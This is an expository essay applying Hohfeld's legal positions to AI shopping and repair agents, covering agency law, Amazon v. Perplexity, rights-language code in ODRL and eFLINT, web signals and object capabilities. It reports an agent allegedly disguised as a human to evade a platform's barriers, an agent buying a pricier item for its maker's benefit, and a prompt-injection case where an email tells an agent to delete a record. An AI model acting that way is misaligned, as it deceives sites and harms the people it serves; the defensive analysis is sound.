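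Ben may gain nothing from a claim against a program that has no money. Markovich defines a duty in terms of a claim to compensation, so an agent that no court could order to pay would have no duty. One solution is to give the agent assets. Roman law denied slaves legal personhood, but a master could give a slave a fund to trade with, called a *peculium*. Creditors could recover up to the value of the fund for dealings connected with it, and the full debt if the master had ordered the transaction. If Ada set aside $5,000 for her agent in the same way, Ben could collect from that fund.

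The better reply is that a duty is also useful before anyone breaches it, because it gives developers a standard to build to. But this doesn't show that the duty has to be the agent's. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that AI agents can do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them, and that they will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. A developer could therefore build an agent to refuse anything that would be illegal for a human in Ada's shop to do. That avoids creating a new kind of legal actor, though the comparison is unclear for acts no human could perform, such as reading ten thousand price pages in a minute.

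### A specification with no legal holder

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying agency law directly to software and instead treats the law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". On this view, Ada can write "duty to Ben: leave the stock record alone" into her agent's rules to mean that the program should not alter the record, without claiming that a program owes anybody anything.

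Because the vocabulary is legal, Ada may wrongly think that typing Privilege(agent, Ben, sell) into the file changes her position toward Ben. A designer can reply that such a file is inaccurate, because each permission in it should depend on an actual person's legal position. For example, "May read the price page" is correct because Ada has a privilege of reading it. The file can allow less than Ada's own positions do, but should never allow more.

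The specification reading therefore complements the instrument reading. Ada's legal positions determine which rules she can properly give the agent, and the file contains those rules. The duty-bearer reading is a proposal to change the law, so Ada shouldn't write her file as if a legislature had already adopted it.

### Actual and apparent authority

If Ada employed a person to buy bicycles, agency law would determine what he could commit her to. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, with the consent of both.

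A legal agent has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably understands the principal to want. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. The US Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. The instructions don't mention a carrier, so the agent has implied authority to choose one, and can reasonably choose UPS if the Postal Service has been unreliable. If he spends $150, he exceeds his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

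*Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider believes. A person has it when a third party reasonably believes that he has authority, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Suppose Ada's website lists Finn as her buyer, but she has privately given him the same $300 limit as her AI agent. He accepts Ben's $400 offer:

1. Because of the limit, Finn has no privilege toward Ada of accepting: ¬Privilege(Finn, Ada, accept).
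2. Ben has seen the website and doesn't know about the limit, so he reasonably believes that Finn may buy the bicycle. This gives Finn the power to bind Ada: Power(Finn, Ada, accept).
3. Ada owes Ben $400, and Finn may owe Ada compensation.

Someone with apparent authority but no actual authority has a power without a privilege, as Ada does over the bicycles that Ben entrusts to her. If Ben knew about the limit, Finn would lack the power because Ben's belief in Finn's authority would be unreasonable. Finn would also lack it if Ada had done nothing to suggest that he was her buyer and Ben had only Finn's word for it.

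We can't put the AI agent in Finn's place. According to the Restatement's comments, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Finn agreed to work under Ada's control, which software doesn't do. Finn also has a reason to respect his limit, because he may have to pay if he exceeds it. If he had neither kind of authority, Ben could normally recover his losses from Finn for having claimed to represent Ada, but he couldn't recover anything from a program.

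Loyalty is another difficulty. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that finds an item for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty to the buyer. If the agent is software, the buyer needs a claim against the company and may never discover the cheaper offer. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed.

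### Contracts that no human has read

US law allows software to form contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which calls such software an "electronic agent", although it isn't an agent in the sense used by the Restatement of Agency. Under the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So if Ada's agent orders brake pads from Ben's website while both of them are asleep, she can owe him the price. Under the federal E-SIGN Act (2000), a contract doesn't lose legal effect solely because software took part in forming it, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

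The uniform act takes the instrument reading: it treats an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The act assumes software that follows preset programming, but it recognizes that software might one day act autonomously and leaves it to the courts to adapt.

These statutes therefore don't clearly settle whether Ada has to pay if her agent ignores her $300 limit. A court could attribute the $400 purchase to her because she put the agent to work. Or it could borrow the test for apparent authority and ask whether Ben reasonably relied on something Ada had done. The second approach is fairer when something has obviously gone wrong. If the agent of a two-person shop orders 9,000 bicycle pumps, Ben should check with Ada before he ships them.

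### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and place orders. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to evade technical barriers, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out software that doesn't look at Amazon's advertising, The Indian Express reports in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

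There are three pairs of parties, and each has its own relations:

| Parties | Relation | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and Amazon | The customer has an account and may shop under Amazon's terms. | May she shop by means of software that doesn't identify itself? |
| Customer and Perplexity | She has asked the Assistant to use her account, so Perplexity doesn't wrong her merely by helping it do so. | What does Perplexity owe her if the Assistant buys the wrong thing? |
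| Amazon and Perplexity | Amazon has repeatedly asked Perplexity to stop. | Does Perplexity owe Amazon a duty to stay out, and has it gone in? |

The customer can't release Perplexity from a duty Perplexity owes to Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in *Van Buren*, to Power Ventures, which kept accessing Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter. Facebook's users had voluntarily given Power Ventures their logins, but Facebook could still revoke Power Ventures' access. Judge Maxine Chesney relied on this decision when she issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold later that month.

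On August 4, it vacated the injunction. The judges did not need to decide whose permission counted, because they thought that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person.
2. The Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool and not a person.
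3. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.
4. The customer's own browser sends the requests to Amazon, so it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers.

The court thus adopted the instrument reading and decided whose instrument the Assistant was. Its answer depended heavily on which computer sent the requests. If Ada's agent ran in a browser on her laptop, its visits to Ben's website would count as hers. If the same agent ran in its developer's data centre, they might count as the developer's. Ben would see the same altered record either way, so the agent's location is an odd basis for deciding whom he can sue, though it may follow from a statute about "access". Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before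 it and did not set a general rule for AI agents.

The ruling also leaves Amazon free to use technical barriers, because even if a customer is free to use the Assistant, that doesn't give the customer a claim that Amazon let it in. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since blocked Meta's AI model Muse from its store.

The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on September 10, after Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. Amazon then filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin, it alleged that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeals court. That could undermine step 3. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that in the latest ruling, on December 1, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims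 about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The ruling allows Amazon to try to prove those claims but does not establish that Perplexity broke the law.

### A right to delegate

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a rule for the customer's relation to the platform. An account holder would have a "delegation right" to authorize an automated proxy to use her existing account privileges. They attach four conditions, which are easy to apply to the login that Ben gave Ada's shop for marking his bicycles as repaired:

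- The right is *revocable*. Ada can end the agent's authority whenever she likes.
- It is *identity-preserving*. The agent acts as Ada's representative and doesn't become a new account holder.
- It is *scope-limited*. Ben's terms don't let Ada look at his stock quantities, so the agent may not look at them either.
- It is *mode-specific*. It concerns whether Ada may use software for something that she may already do by hand.

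In Hohfeld's terms, this "right" combines at least two positions. Ada has a power to authorize the agent, and she has a claim that Ben not shut it out merely because it is software. The claim is the controversial part. Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements. "Platform Control" gives Ben a privilege to block any software. "User Control" gives Ada a protected right to use it. "Certified Delegation", which they favour, gives her that protection only if the agent meets verifiable requirements, such as keeping records that others can audit and limiting how often it sends requests.

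They argue on economic grounds that if Ben can lock the agent out at any time, Ada and her software supplier have little reason to spend money adapting it to his system. If he can never lock it out, the supplier has too little reason to prevent harm to Ben and his other customers. Certification reduces the combined loss in their simulations, but they chose the parameter values for illustration rather than estimating them from a real dispute. The proposal is a sensible compromise for large platforms, but for Ben, who runs one small website, checking certificates might cost more than the agent saves him.

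### A person behind every agent

A delegation right is little help to Ben if he can't find out whose agent has visited his site. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and that somebody gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap". The gap also affects benefits, since someone has to own whatever the agent produces.

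The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed in November 2026, would register each AI system as a legal *object* anchored to one or more identified legal persons. The system would be cryptographically tied to a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with parts that a computer can execute, and software would evaluate the system's acts against that document as they happened. The responsible person could revoke the system's authority through a "legal kill switch".

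Under AULA, as under the instrument reading, the agent isn't a party. In Hohfeld's scheme, it would be a holding, like one of Ada's bicycles. A registry entry would give Ben a name, but it wouldn't settle whether Ada had a duty to him or had breached it. If the entry listed both Ada and her software supplier, they could still argue over who should pay. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. These could include agents deliberately left unregistered, which are the kind Ben would most want to trace. Nobody has yet shown empirically that the framework works.

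### Answering for the agent

Suppose Ben does trace the agent to Ada. It marked one of his bicycles as repaired when nobody had touched it, because of a malfunction she could not reasonably have foreseen. She may owe him no compensation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people who deploy AI agents have a responsibility that doesn't depend on fault, which they call "strict moral answerability". On their view, Ada would have to answer to Ben because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

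Hohfeld's second-order terms fit this well. Ben has a power to demand a justification, and Ada has the matching liability. Like the innkeeper before a traveller asks for a room, she owes him nothing yet. Once he makes the demand, she has a duty to give him her reasons:

Power(Ben, Ada, demand) ↔ □(demand → Duty(Ada, Ben, justify))

This is a moral power, so a court wouldn't necessarily enforce it. The duty falls on Ada, not the agent. The agent can produce a log or an explanation, but only Ada can justify having given it access to Ben's record.

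Baum and colleagues describe what she would have to justify. Reviewing each act as it happens would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so the principal sets a "normative agenda" beforehand, consisting of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Four things can go wrong:

- *Specification:* Ada forgot to write that a mechanic must finish the repair first.
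- *Translation:* She wrote the rule, but the software represented it wrongly.
- *Compliance:* The software had the right rule and the agent broke it.
- *Inspection:* The agent had made the same mistake in March, and Ada never read the log.

Ben needs to know which of the four failures occurred before he can decide whether to complain to Ada or to her software supplier. If she had ignored the log since March, he would also learn that she was at fault after all, and he might then have a claim to compensation. An explanation won't repair his bicycle, though, and Ada could treat the duty as a formality and send him a polite letter.

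## Rights languages that machines can read

Somebody has to write the rules for Ada's agent in a form that software can process. Computer scientists have designed several *rights languages* for this, which are formal notations for who may or must do what with a file, a film or a contract. The choice of language matters to Ben because a position he negotiated with Ada will be missing from the agent's rules if the language can't express it.

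In *Agent Jurisprudence*, a column from the late 1990s, Huhns and Singh gave an example that makes a good test for a rights language. Bob has granted Alice the privilege of reading his files. As the owner, he has the power to grant that privilege to anyone, but he may or may not also have the power to revoke it. A rights language should be able to state the two powers separately. Huhns and Singh knew of no working web system based on Hohfeld's concepts.

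### What each language can state

In the early 1990s, Layman Allen and Charles Saxon published A-Hohfeld, a language designed to expose ambiguity in legal texts. It formally defines all eight positions, and a drafter uses these definitions to write out each possible reading of a rule. Suppose Ben's terms read "Ada may change the record if the mechanic has finished and Ben agrees or the shop is closed". The conditions can be grouped in two ways, and "may" could mean a privilege or a power, so the sentence has at least four readings. Allen and Saxon found 2,560 readings of a university library's four-sentence regulations.

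MPEG-21 REL, an international standard from 2004, is a rights language for digital media. A licence grants someone a right over a resource, sometimes on conditions such as payment. The right called "issue" lets its holder create licences for other people. A film distributor could use it to let a shop sell viewing rights to customers. "Issue" is a power in Hohfeld's sense, and the language has a separate right to revoke licences.

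LegalRuleML, which the standards body OASIS approved in 2021, is a format for legal rules in general. It has elements for obligations, permissions, prohibitions and rights, and can record both the party who bears a position and the other party. It has no separate element for a power, so an author would have to describe one through rules for when one thing counts as another.

*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes Symboleo as a language for formalizing and executing contracts. Its two main elements are obligations and powers, each between a debtor and a creditor. Exercising a power can create, suspend or end an obligation.

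The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that developers of data-sharing infrastructure have adopted. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines three kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions and duties.

Two languages build on Hohfeld directly. eFLINT is a programming language for norms, and van Binsbergen and colleagues (2025) reflect on eleven software systems that use it. In *DPCL*, Sileno, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2022) present a language centred on all eight of Hohfeld's terms, with particular emphasis on power. They call it primarily a "template" and not a fully fledged formal language, so a developer would still have to decide what some of its statements mean.

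Each column covers a position and its correlative:

| Language | Claim and duty | Privilege and no-claim | Power and liability | Immunity and disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Hohfeld | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MPEG-21 REL | No, only conditions on a grant | A granted use | Yes, through "issue" and "revoke" | Only as the absence of a grant |
| LegalRuleML | Yes | Permission | Only indirectly | Only indirectly |
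| Symboleo | Yes | Only as the absence of an obligation | Yes | Only as the absence of a power |
| ODRL | Duty, but no separate place for the claimant | Permission | Partly, for granting use to others | No |
| eFLINT | Yes | A permitted act | Yes | With an extra condition on the act's effects |
| DPCL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Ben's terms in ODRL

Ben is willing to let Ada's AI agent read his stock record and add repair notes. He forbids it to delete entries, and he wants to be able to withdraw the permission. In ODRL, his terms could look like this (the line numbers are not part of the code, and a working file also needs a line that links to W3C's vocabulary):

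```
 1  { "@type": "Agreement",
 2    "uid": "urn:example:ben-terms-1",
 3    "profile": "urn:example:stock-profile",
 4    "conflict": "prohibit",
 5    "assigner": "urn:example:ben",
 6    "assignee": "urn:example:ada",
 7    "target": "urn:example:stock-record",
 8    "permission": [ { "action": "read" },
 9                    { "action": "annotate" } ],
10    "prohibition": [ { "action": "urn:example:delete-entry" } ] }
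```

Line 10 uses "delete-entry", an action that Ben has to define himself because ODRL's own "delete" doesn't fit. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* (2018) defines "delete" as permanently removing all copies of something after using it. That works as a duty for someone who has rented a film. As a prohibition in Ben's terms, it would forbid Ada to clean up her own copies of the record and would not cover deleting single entries. Ben defines "delete-entry" in a *profile*, a separate list of extra terms, which line 3 identifies. Software that doesn't recognize the profile must stop processing the policy.

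| Lines | What they capture | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ben has granted these terms. With "Offer" in place of "Agreement", he would only have proposed them. | What Ada did to accept them. |
| 3 and 10 | Ada must not delete entries. | The meaning of "delete-entry", which is in another file. |
| 4 | The prohibition prevails over a conflicting permission. | Conflicts with what Ada owes to other people. |
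| 5–6 | Ben issued the rules and Ada received them. | Who may complain, and the limit to acts by Ada's agent. |
| 7 | The rules concern the stock record. | Who else has a position over it. |
| 8 | Ada may obtain data from the record. | Whether Ben may block her. |
| 9 | Ada may add comments without changing anything else. | The limit to repair notes, which would need a further condition. |
| None | | Ben's power to revoke. |

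The assignee is Ada, but under ODRL it could be her agent instead, since a party can be "a person or thing". Ben could also name Ada and add a condition limiting which software she uses.

W3C's ODRL standard defines a permission as the "ability" to perform an action and a prohibition as the "inability" to do so. Read literally, this is wrong for Ben's terms, because Ada's agent can delete an entry whenever its login lets it, whatever the policy contains. The standard also provides for *remedies*, duties that follow when someone has infringed a prohibition, and nobody could infringe a prohibition that made the action impossible. It makes more sense to read an ODRL prohibition as a duty to refrain.

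The assigner is the party who issues the rule, not necessarily the party to whom that duty is owed. Here the assigner happens to be Ben. But if Ada writes a policy for her own agent and includes the ban on deletion, she is the assigner, and the policy doesn't mention Ben, whose record it is. A remedy can name him, for example as the party Ada must inform or compensate, but the recipient of a remedy isn't always the person wronged. In one of W3C's examples, a person who fails to delete a document as agreed has to pay ten euros to a charity. ODRL remedies also follow automatically, so they don't fit a contract under which the creditor first has to declare a breach.

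Revocation is the largest loss. Ben can set an expiry date, but that doesn't help if he changes his mind earlier. He can publish a new policy and add a line to the old one identifying its replacement. Software must then treat the old policy as void. The model doesn't limit who may add that line. If Ada's agent can edit the file, it can replace Ben's policy with its own, and a program that follows the standard will process the replacement.

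Ben could try to close this gap by defining a "revoke" action in his profile and giving himself permission to perform it on the policy. The rule would permit him to revoke the policy but wouldn't make his revocation effective. Lindahl's definition of power had the same fault. ODRL comes closer to a power with the action "grantUse", which lets an assignee create policies for third parties. So Ben could let Ada pass on her access, but he couldn't state in the same vocabulary that he can end her access.

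### The same terms in eFLINT

An eFLINT program declares types of facts, acts and duties. An act is permitted while its "Holds when" condition is true, and performing it can create or terminate facts. Here are Ben's terms again:

```
 1  Fact owner
 2  Fact repairer
 3  Fact entry
 4  Fact licence  Identified by owner * repairer
 5  Fact noted    Identified by entry
 6  Fact deleted  Identified by repairer * entry

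 7  Act read-record   Actor repairer  Related to owner
 8    Holds when licence(owner, repairer)

 9  Act add-note      Actor repairer  Related to owner, entry
10    Holds when licence(owner, repairer)
11    Creates noted(entry)

12  Act delete-entry  Actor repairer  Related to entry
13    Creates deleted(repairer, entry)

14  Duty spare-entry  Holder repairer  Claimant owner  Related to entry
15    Holds when owner
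16    Violated when deleted(repairer, entry)

17  Act grant         Actor owner  Related to repairer
18    Holds when owner
19    Creates licence(owner, repairer)

20  Act revoke        Actor owner  Related to repairer
21    Holds when licence(owner, repairer)
22    Terminates licence(owner, repairer)
```

| Lines | What they capture | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The parties, the entries and the facts that can change. | Whether those facts are true in Ben's shop. |
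| 7–8 | Ada may read the record while she has a licence from Ben. | Whether anyone may block her. |
| 9–11 | Ada may add a note to an entry. | The wording of the note. |
| 12–13 | Deleting an entry is always a violation, because no condition ever permits it. | Any means of stopping it. |
| 14–16 | Ada owes it to Ben not to delete entries, so he is the one who may complain. | What he can obtain by complaining. |
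| 17–19 | Ben can give Ada a licence. | Proof that a message really came from Ben. |
| 20–22 | Ben can take the licence back. | Who may rewrite lines 1 to 22. |

To run the program, we tell it that Ben is an owner, Ada is a repairer and the red touring bicycle is an entry. Then we give it a series of acts:

1. Ben performs "grant". This creates a licence, and lines 8 and 10 now permit Ada to read and to add notes.
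2. Ada's agent adds a note, which is permitted.
3. The agent deletes the entry. The program reports a violation because the act wasn't permitted, and a second one because Ada has breached her duty to Ben.
4. Ben performs "revoke", which ends the licence. Ada's duty to leave the entries alone remains, since it never depended on the licence.
5. The agent reads the record again. The program reports another violation.

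The two reports in step 3 are of different kinds. *eFLINT* (Van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls a series of acts *action-compliant* if each act was permitted, and *duty-compliant* if nobody violated a duty. In its example, a child named Bob asks his mother Alice for help with his homework, which gives her a duty to help. Alice helps only after the homework is due, so she violates her duty even though all the acts were permitted.

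The deletion in step 3 takes effect even though Ben had forbidden it. Van Binsbergen and colleagues chose this rule to separate permission from power, and it would give the right answer for the sale of Ben's bicycles to Cleo. But an author who wants a disability has to write it in. In the version above, Dan, who has nothing to do with the record, could only terminate a licence from Dan, which doesn't exist. If "revoke" had a separate place for the person doing the revoking, and Dan tried to revoke Ada's licence, the program would report a violation and still end the licence. To prevent this, the author can add "When Enabled", followed by the act, so that the effect occurs only if the act was permitted.

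A permission in eFLINT has no direction. Ada either may add a note or may not, so the program's author can't directly express that she may do so as against Ben but not as against his insurer. The author would have to give the insurer a separate duty like the one in line 14.

eFLINT does deal well with claims against everyone. Line 15 is a general rule, so it gives a duty to each repairer the program knows of, including one who opens a shop next year.

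The language also lets a later declaration override or extend an earlier one, so anyone who can send code to the program could add a line that permits repairers to delete entries. Line 14 would still record a breach of duty until the same person overrode that line too. eFLINT can therefore express Ben's power over the licence, but it leaves the power to change the rules to whoever controls the computer.

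### When the rules are silent

Neither version of Ben's terms mentions changing a quantity in the record from 10 to 9. De Oliveira Lima, Griffo and colleagues (2021), in *Casting the Light of the Theory of Opposition onto Hohfeld's Fundamental Legal Concepts*, allow for an open conception of law, in which the law may be incomplete and a weak permission differs from a strong one. Software needs a rule for cases the terms don't cover, even if the rule is only to stop and ask.

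W3C's model appears to set no general default for acts that no rule mentions. Of two programs reading the same file, one could therefore let Ada's agent change the quantity and the other could refuse. Ben shouldn't assume that leaving an act out of an ODRL policy forbids it. He can prohibit "modify", which covers changes to existing content but doesn't include "annotate". MPEG-21 REL has a clearer default, under which software authorizes only uses for which it finds a grant.

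eFLINT treats three kinds of silence differently:

- An *institutional act*, such as deleting an entry under Ben's terms, is a violation unless some rule permits it.
- A *physical act*, such as sending a command to a database, is permitted unless the author has linked it to a forbidden institutional act.
- A *fact* that nobody has settled counts as false if its type is "closed". If its type is "open", the program stops with an error when it needs the answer.

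The second default is risky for Ben. If the author links the "delete" command to "delete-entry", the program reports a violation whenever the agent uses the command, but not when the agent tricks Ben's assistant into deleting the entry, unless the author thought of that route too. The open type is more helpful because if "Ben has agreed to this change" is open, missing information leads to an error, and Ada can have the agent respond by asking Ben.

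When eFLINT fills in "Holds when" for a type with unlimited possible values, it checks only values it has already stored. If line 9 had included the wording of each note, the agent could have added only notes whose text was already stored. Writing "Replaced front brake cable" for the first time would have been a violation.

Silence also causes a technical problem, because a program that derives a privilege has to infer that no duty exists from its failure to find one. The standard eFLINT interpreter sometimes mishandles negation and reaches conclusions inconsistent with its own rules, as van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledge. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios*, give the language a different formal basis, and a second interpreter that resolves the problem is now in industrial use for data-sharing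 transactions. That interpreter is the better choice for programs that derive privileges.

### When the rules conflict

In ODRL, some actions include others. "Use" is the most general, and it includes "read", "print" and "modify". A permission or prohibition for a general action passes down to the specific ones, so a policy can contradict itself without mentioning the same action twice. *Towards Formal Semantics for ODRL Policies* examined ambiguities of this kind in an earlier version of the language. Version 2.2 lets the author choose among three strategies:

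- With "perm", the permission prevails.
- With "prohibit", the prohibition prevails.
- With "invalid", the whole policy is void. This is the default.

Suppose Ben had left out line 4 and written the natural policy, that Ada may use the record but must not delete entries. "Use" includes "modify", which includes his "delete-entry", so the two rules conflict and the whole policy is void, including the prohibition. If the software then treats silence as permission, Ben's attempt to forbid deletion leaves Ada's agent free to delete anything. Line 4 prevents this, but only while the policy stands alone. If someone merges Ben's policy with one of Ada's that uses "perm", and any rules conflict, the combined policy is void.

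LegalRuleML uses defeasible rules to handle conflicts. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule overrides it, and the author can state which rule is stronger. This is closer to how lawyers argue, since a specific clause often prevails over a general one.

eFLINT has no separate statement for a prohibition. Forbidding an act means not permitting it, so a direct clash between the two can't arise. If several rules could permit an act, one is enough, but if an act has several preconditions, all of them must be met. An author can therefore put a veto into a precondition. When one step both creates and terminates the same fact, creation prevails. That is an unfortunate default for revocation, because a step that both renewed and withdrew Ada's licence would leave it in force.

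Duties can conflict in eFLINT without making the program inconsistent. If Ada's agent promises one bicycle to both Cleo and Dan, the program can record a duty to each of them and report a violation of whichever duty the agent breaches.

### From Ben's wording to code

Ben is unlikely to write eFLINT himself. Van Binsbergen and colleagues consider it unsuitable even for legal experts. They intend it as a layer beneath FLINT, a simpler language in which lawyers fill in forms for acts, facts and duties. They also stress that interpreting a legal text is subjective and that two experts may reasonably disagree.

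A language model could produce a first draft from Ben's email. The reliability of such drafts would have to be tested, and the choice of labels would largely determine what a test measured. Suppose the email includes "I may end this arrangement at any time", which gives Ben a power. A model that sorts sentences into obligations, permissions and prohibitions will probably label this a permission because of "may", and the test will count that as correct. But if the software treats it as a permission, Ben's notice will break no rule and leave Ada's access in place. A high score with those three labels is therefore no evidence that a model can identify Hohfeld's positions.

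A better test would be to ask the model for the two parties, the act and one of the eight positions. We could catch some errors without an answer key by asking about the same sentence twice, once for Ben's position and once for Ada's, and checking that the answers are correlatives. If the model gives Ben a power and Ada a duty, at least one answer is wrong. This check wouldn't catch a consistent misreading, so Ben should also test the draft on a few cases whose results he knows, such as whether Ada can still read the record after he revokes her licence.

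### Signals to AI systems on the web

All of this assumes that Ben and Ada have dealt with each other. Most visitors to Ben's website have never dealt with him, and he can address them only through signals that their software may not check for.

The oldest of these is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Website owners have used it since 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a formal specification in 2022. A page that no rule matches is open to visitors. If several rules match, the most specific one prevails, and if an allow rule and a disallow rule are equally specific, the page is open. The specification also states that the rules are not a form of access authorization. If Ben lists his price page there, he has asked crawlers to stay away but has not blocked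 access to it. It is also debatable whether the file applies to Ada's agent, since the agent visits one page on her instructions and doesn't crawl the site.

In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on preferences about AI. Its documents, which were still drafts at the end of that year, let a publisher allow or disallow particular uses of content, such as training AI models, or leave the preference unstated. These preferences concern how content is used after someone has obtained it, so Ada's agent couldn't use them to determine whether it may look up a price.

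Really Simple Licensing, which reached version 1.0 in December 2025, lets a site's robots.txt file link to a licence that lists permitted uses, prohibited uses and a price. In Hohfeld's terms, such a licence is often an offer, so an AI company doesn't owe anything just because it has read the file.

Permission manifests are closer to what Ben needs for Ada's agent. Proposals such as agent-permissions.json would let a website list which interactions it accepts from AI agents, like following a link or submitting a form. Websites and developers can choose whether to adopt them.

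| Signal | Latest dated status | Effect by itself |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | IETF specification, 2022 | A request |
| IETF preferences for AI | Drafts, end of 2025 | A preference |
| Really Simple Licensing | Version 1.0, December 2025 | A statement of terms, often an offer |
| Permission manifests | Proposals | A request about particular interactions |

Ben does not create a duty just by publishing any of the four. A duty needs some further rule, and the same signal can have different effects under different rules. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, for example, lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use, which for online content can be done with a machine-readable notice. A rightholder who makes a valid reservation exercises a power, because the reservation ends a privilege that others would otherwise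 have. In a country without such a rule, the same notice might only express the rightholder's wish.

The directive would do little for Ben's price page, because copyright doesn't normally protect individual prices. An agreement could give him more protection. But if Ada's software supplier has promised its customers that its agents will obey robots.txt, it owes that duty to Ada, not to Ben. He would have to get a promise of his own or put the page behind a login.

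An agent can still sensibly follow signals that create no duty. Checking for them takes almost no effort, and Ada learns what Ben wants without having to ask. Her agent's log should still distinguish these signals from those that create a duty, because she may owe Ben an explanation if the agent ignores a request with no legal effect, but compensation if it ignores a valid reservation.

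## Object capabilities compared with legal powers

Ben could also protect his stock record without relying on promises or notices, by using *object capabilities* to control which parts of it Ada's software can reach. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource, such as a file or an account, and lets its holder use it. Holders can pass references on, restrict them and cut them off, much as people grant, limit and revoke legal powers.

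### References that nobody can forge

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. They were designing a supervisor, the core of an operating system, for a computer that ran many users' programs at once. Each program had a numbered list of capabilities. Each entry identified one object, such as a block of memory, and specified whether the program could read it, write to it or run it. To use an object, the program gave the supervisor a number from its list, so it could refer only to objects on the list. It could also start a second program with an empty list, copy some of its own capabilities into that list with restricted access, and later delete the copies.

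This works only if programs can't write entries themselves. The first system with these operations ran on a PDP-1 minicomputer at MIT, and only the operating system could change its lists. Designers at the University of Chicago kept capabilities and ordinary data in separate registers so that users couldn't turn data into capabilities. They never completed their machine.

With an access-control list, Ben's server would store a list of users next to the stock record and check each request against it. With capabilities, the server doesn't need to know who is asking, because anyone who holds the reference can use it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

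### The confused deputy

The classic argument for capabilities is a "nearly true story" that Norm Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler that saved debugging output in any file the user named. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in the company's own directory, so the company gave it a licence to write to files there, which included the billing records. A user learned the billing file's name and entered it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let it overwrite the billing records.

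The user couldn't have overwritten the billing file directly. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the user and the company but no way to specify which it was relying on. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s. With capabilities, the company would give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the user would supply a reference to the debugging file. Typing the billing file's name would not let the compiler overwrite it, because writing to a file would require a reference to it.

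Ada's agent could become a confused deputy through *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Suppose the agent has a reference to Ben's stock record, and a customer who has no access to the record sends an email telling the agent to delete the red touring bicycle from it. Capabilities solved Hardy's problem because the compiler's code fixed which reference to use for which output. A language model chooses between its references partly based on what it reads, so it can still choose the wrong one.

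*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. If Kᵢ is the set of capabilities at step i in a chain of delegation, then Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ, so each party receives at most what the previous one had. The paper claims this rules out the confused deputy, because a deputy never has more access than its caller. That would protect Ben from the customer's email. But it would have stopped Hardy's compiler from recording its statistics, since the users had no access to that file. The rule suits an agent that does only what its caller could do directly. Ada's agent serves customers by using access they lack, so it still has to keep the two sources of authority separate.

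### Direct access and indirect effects

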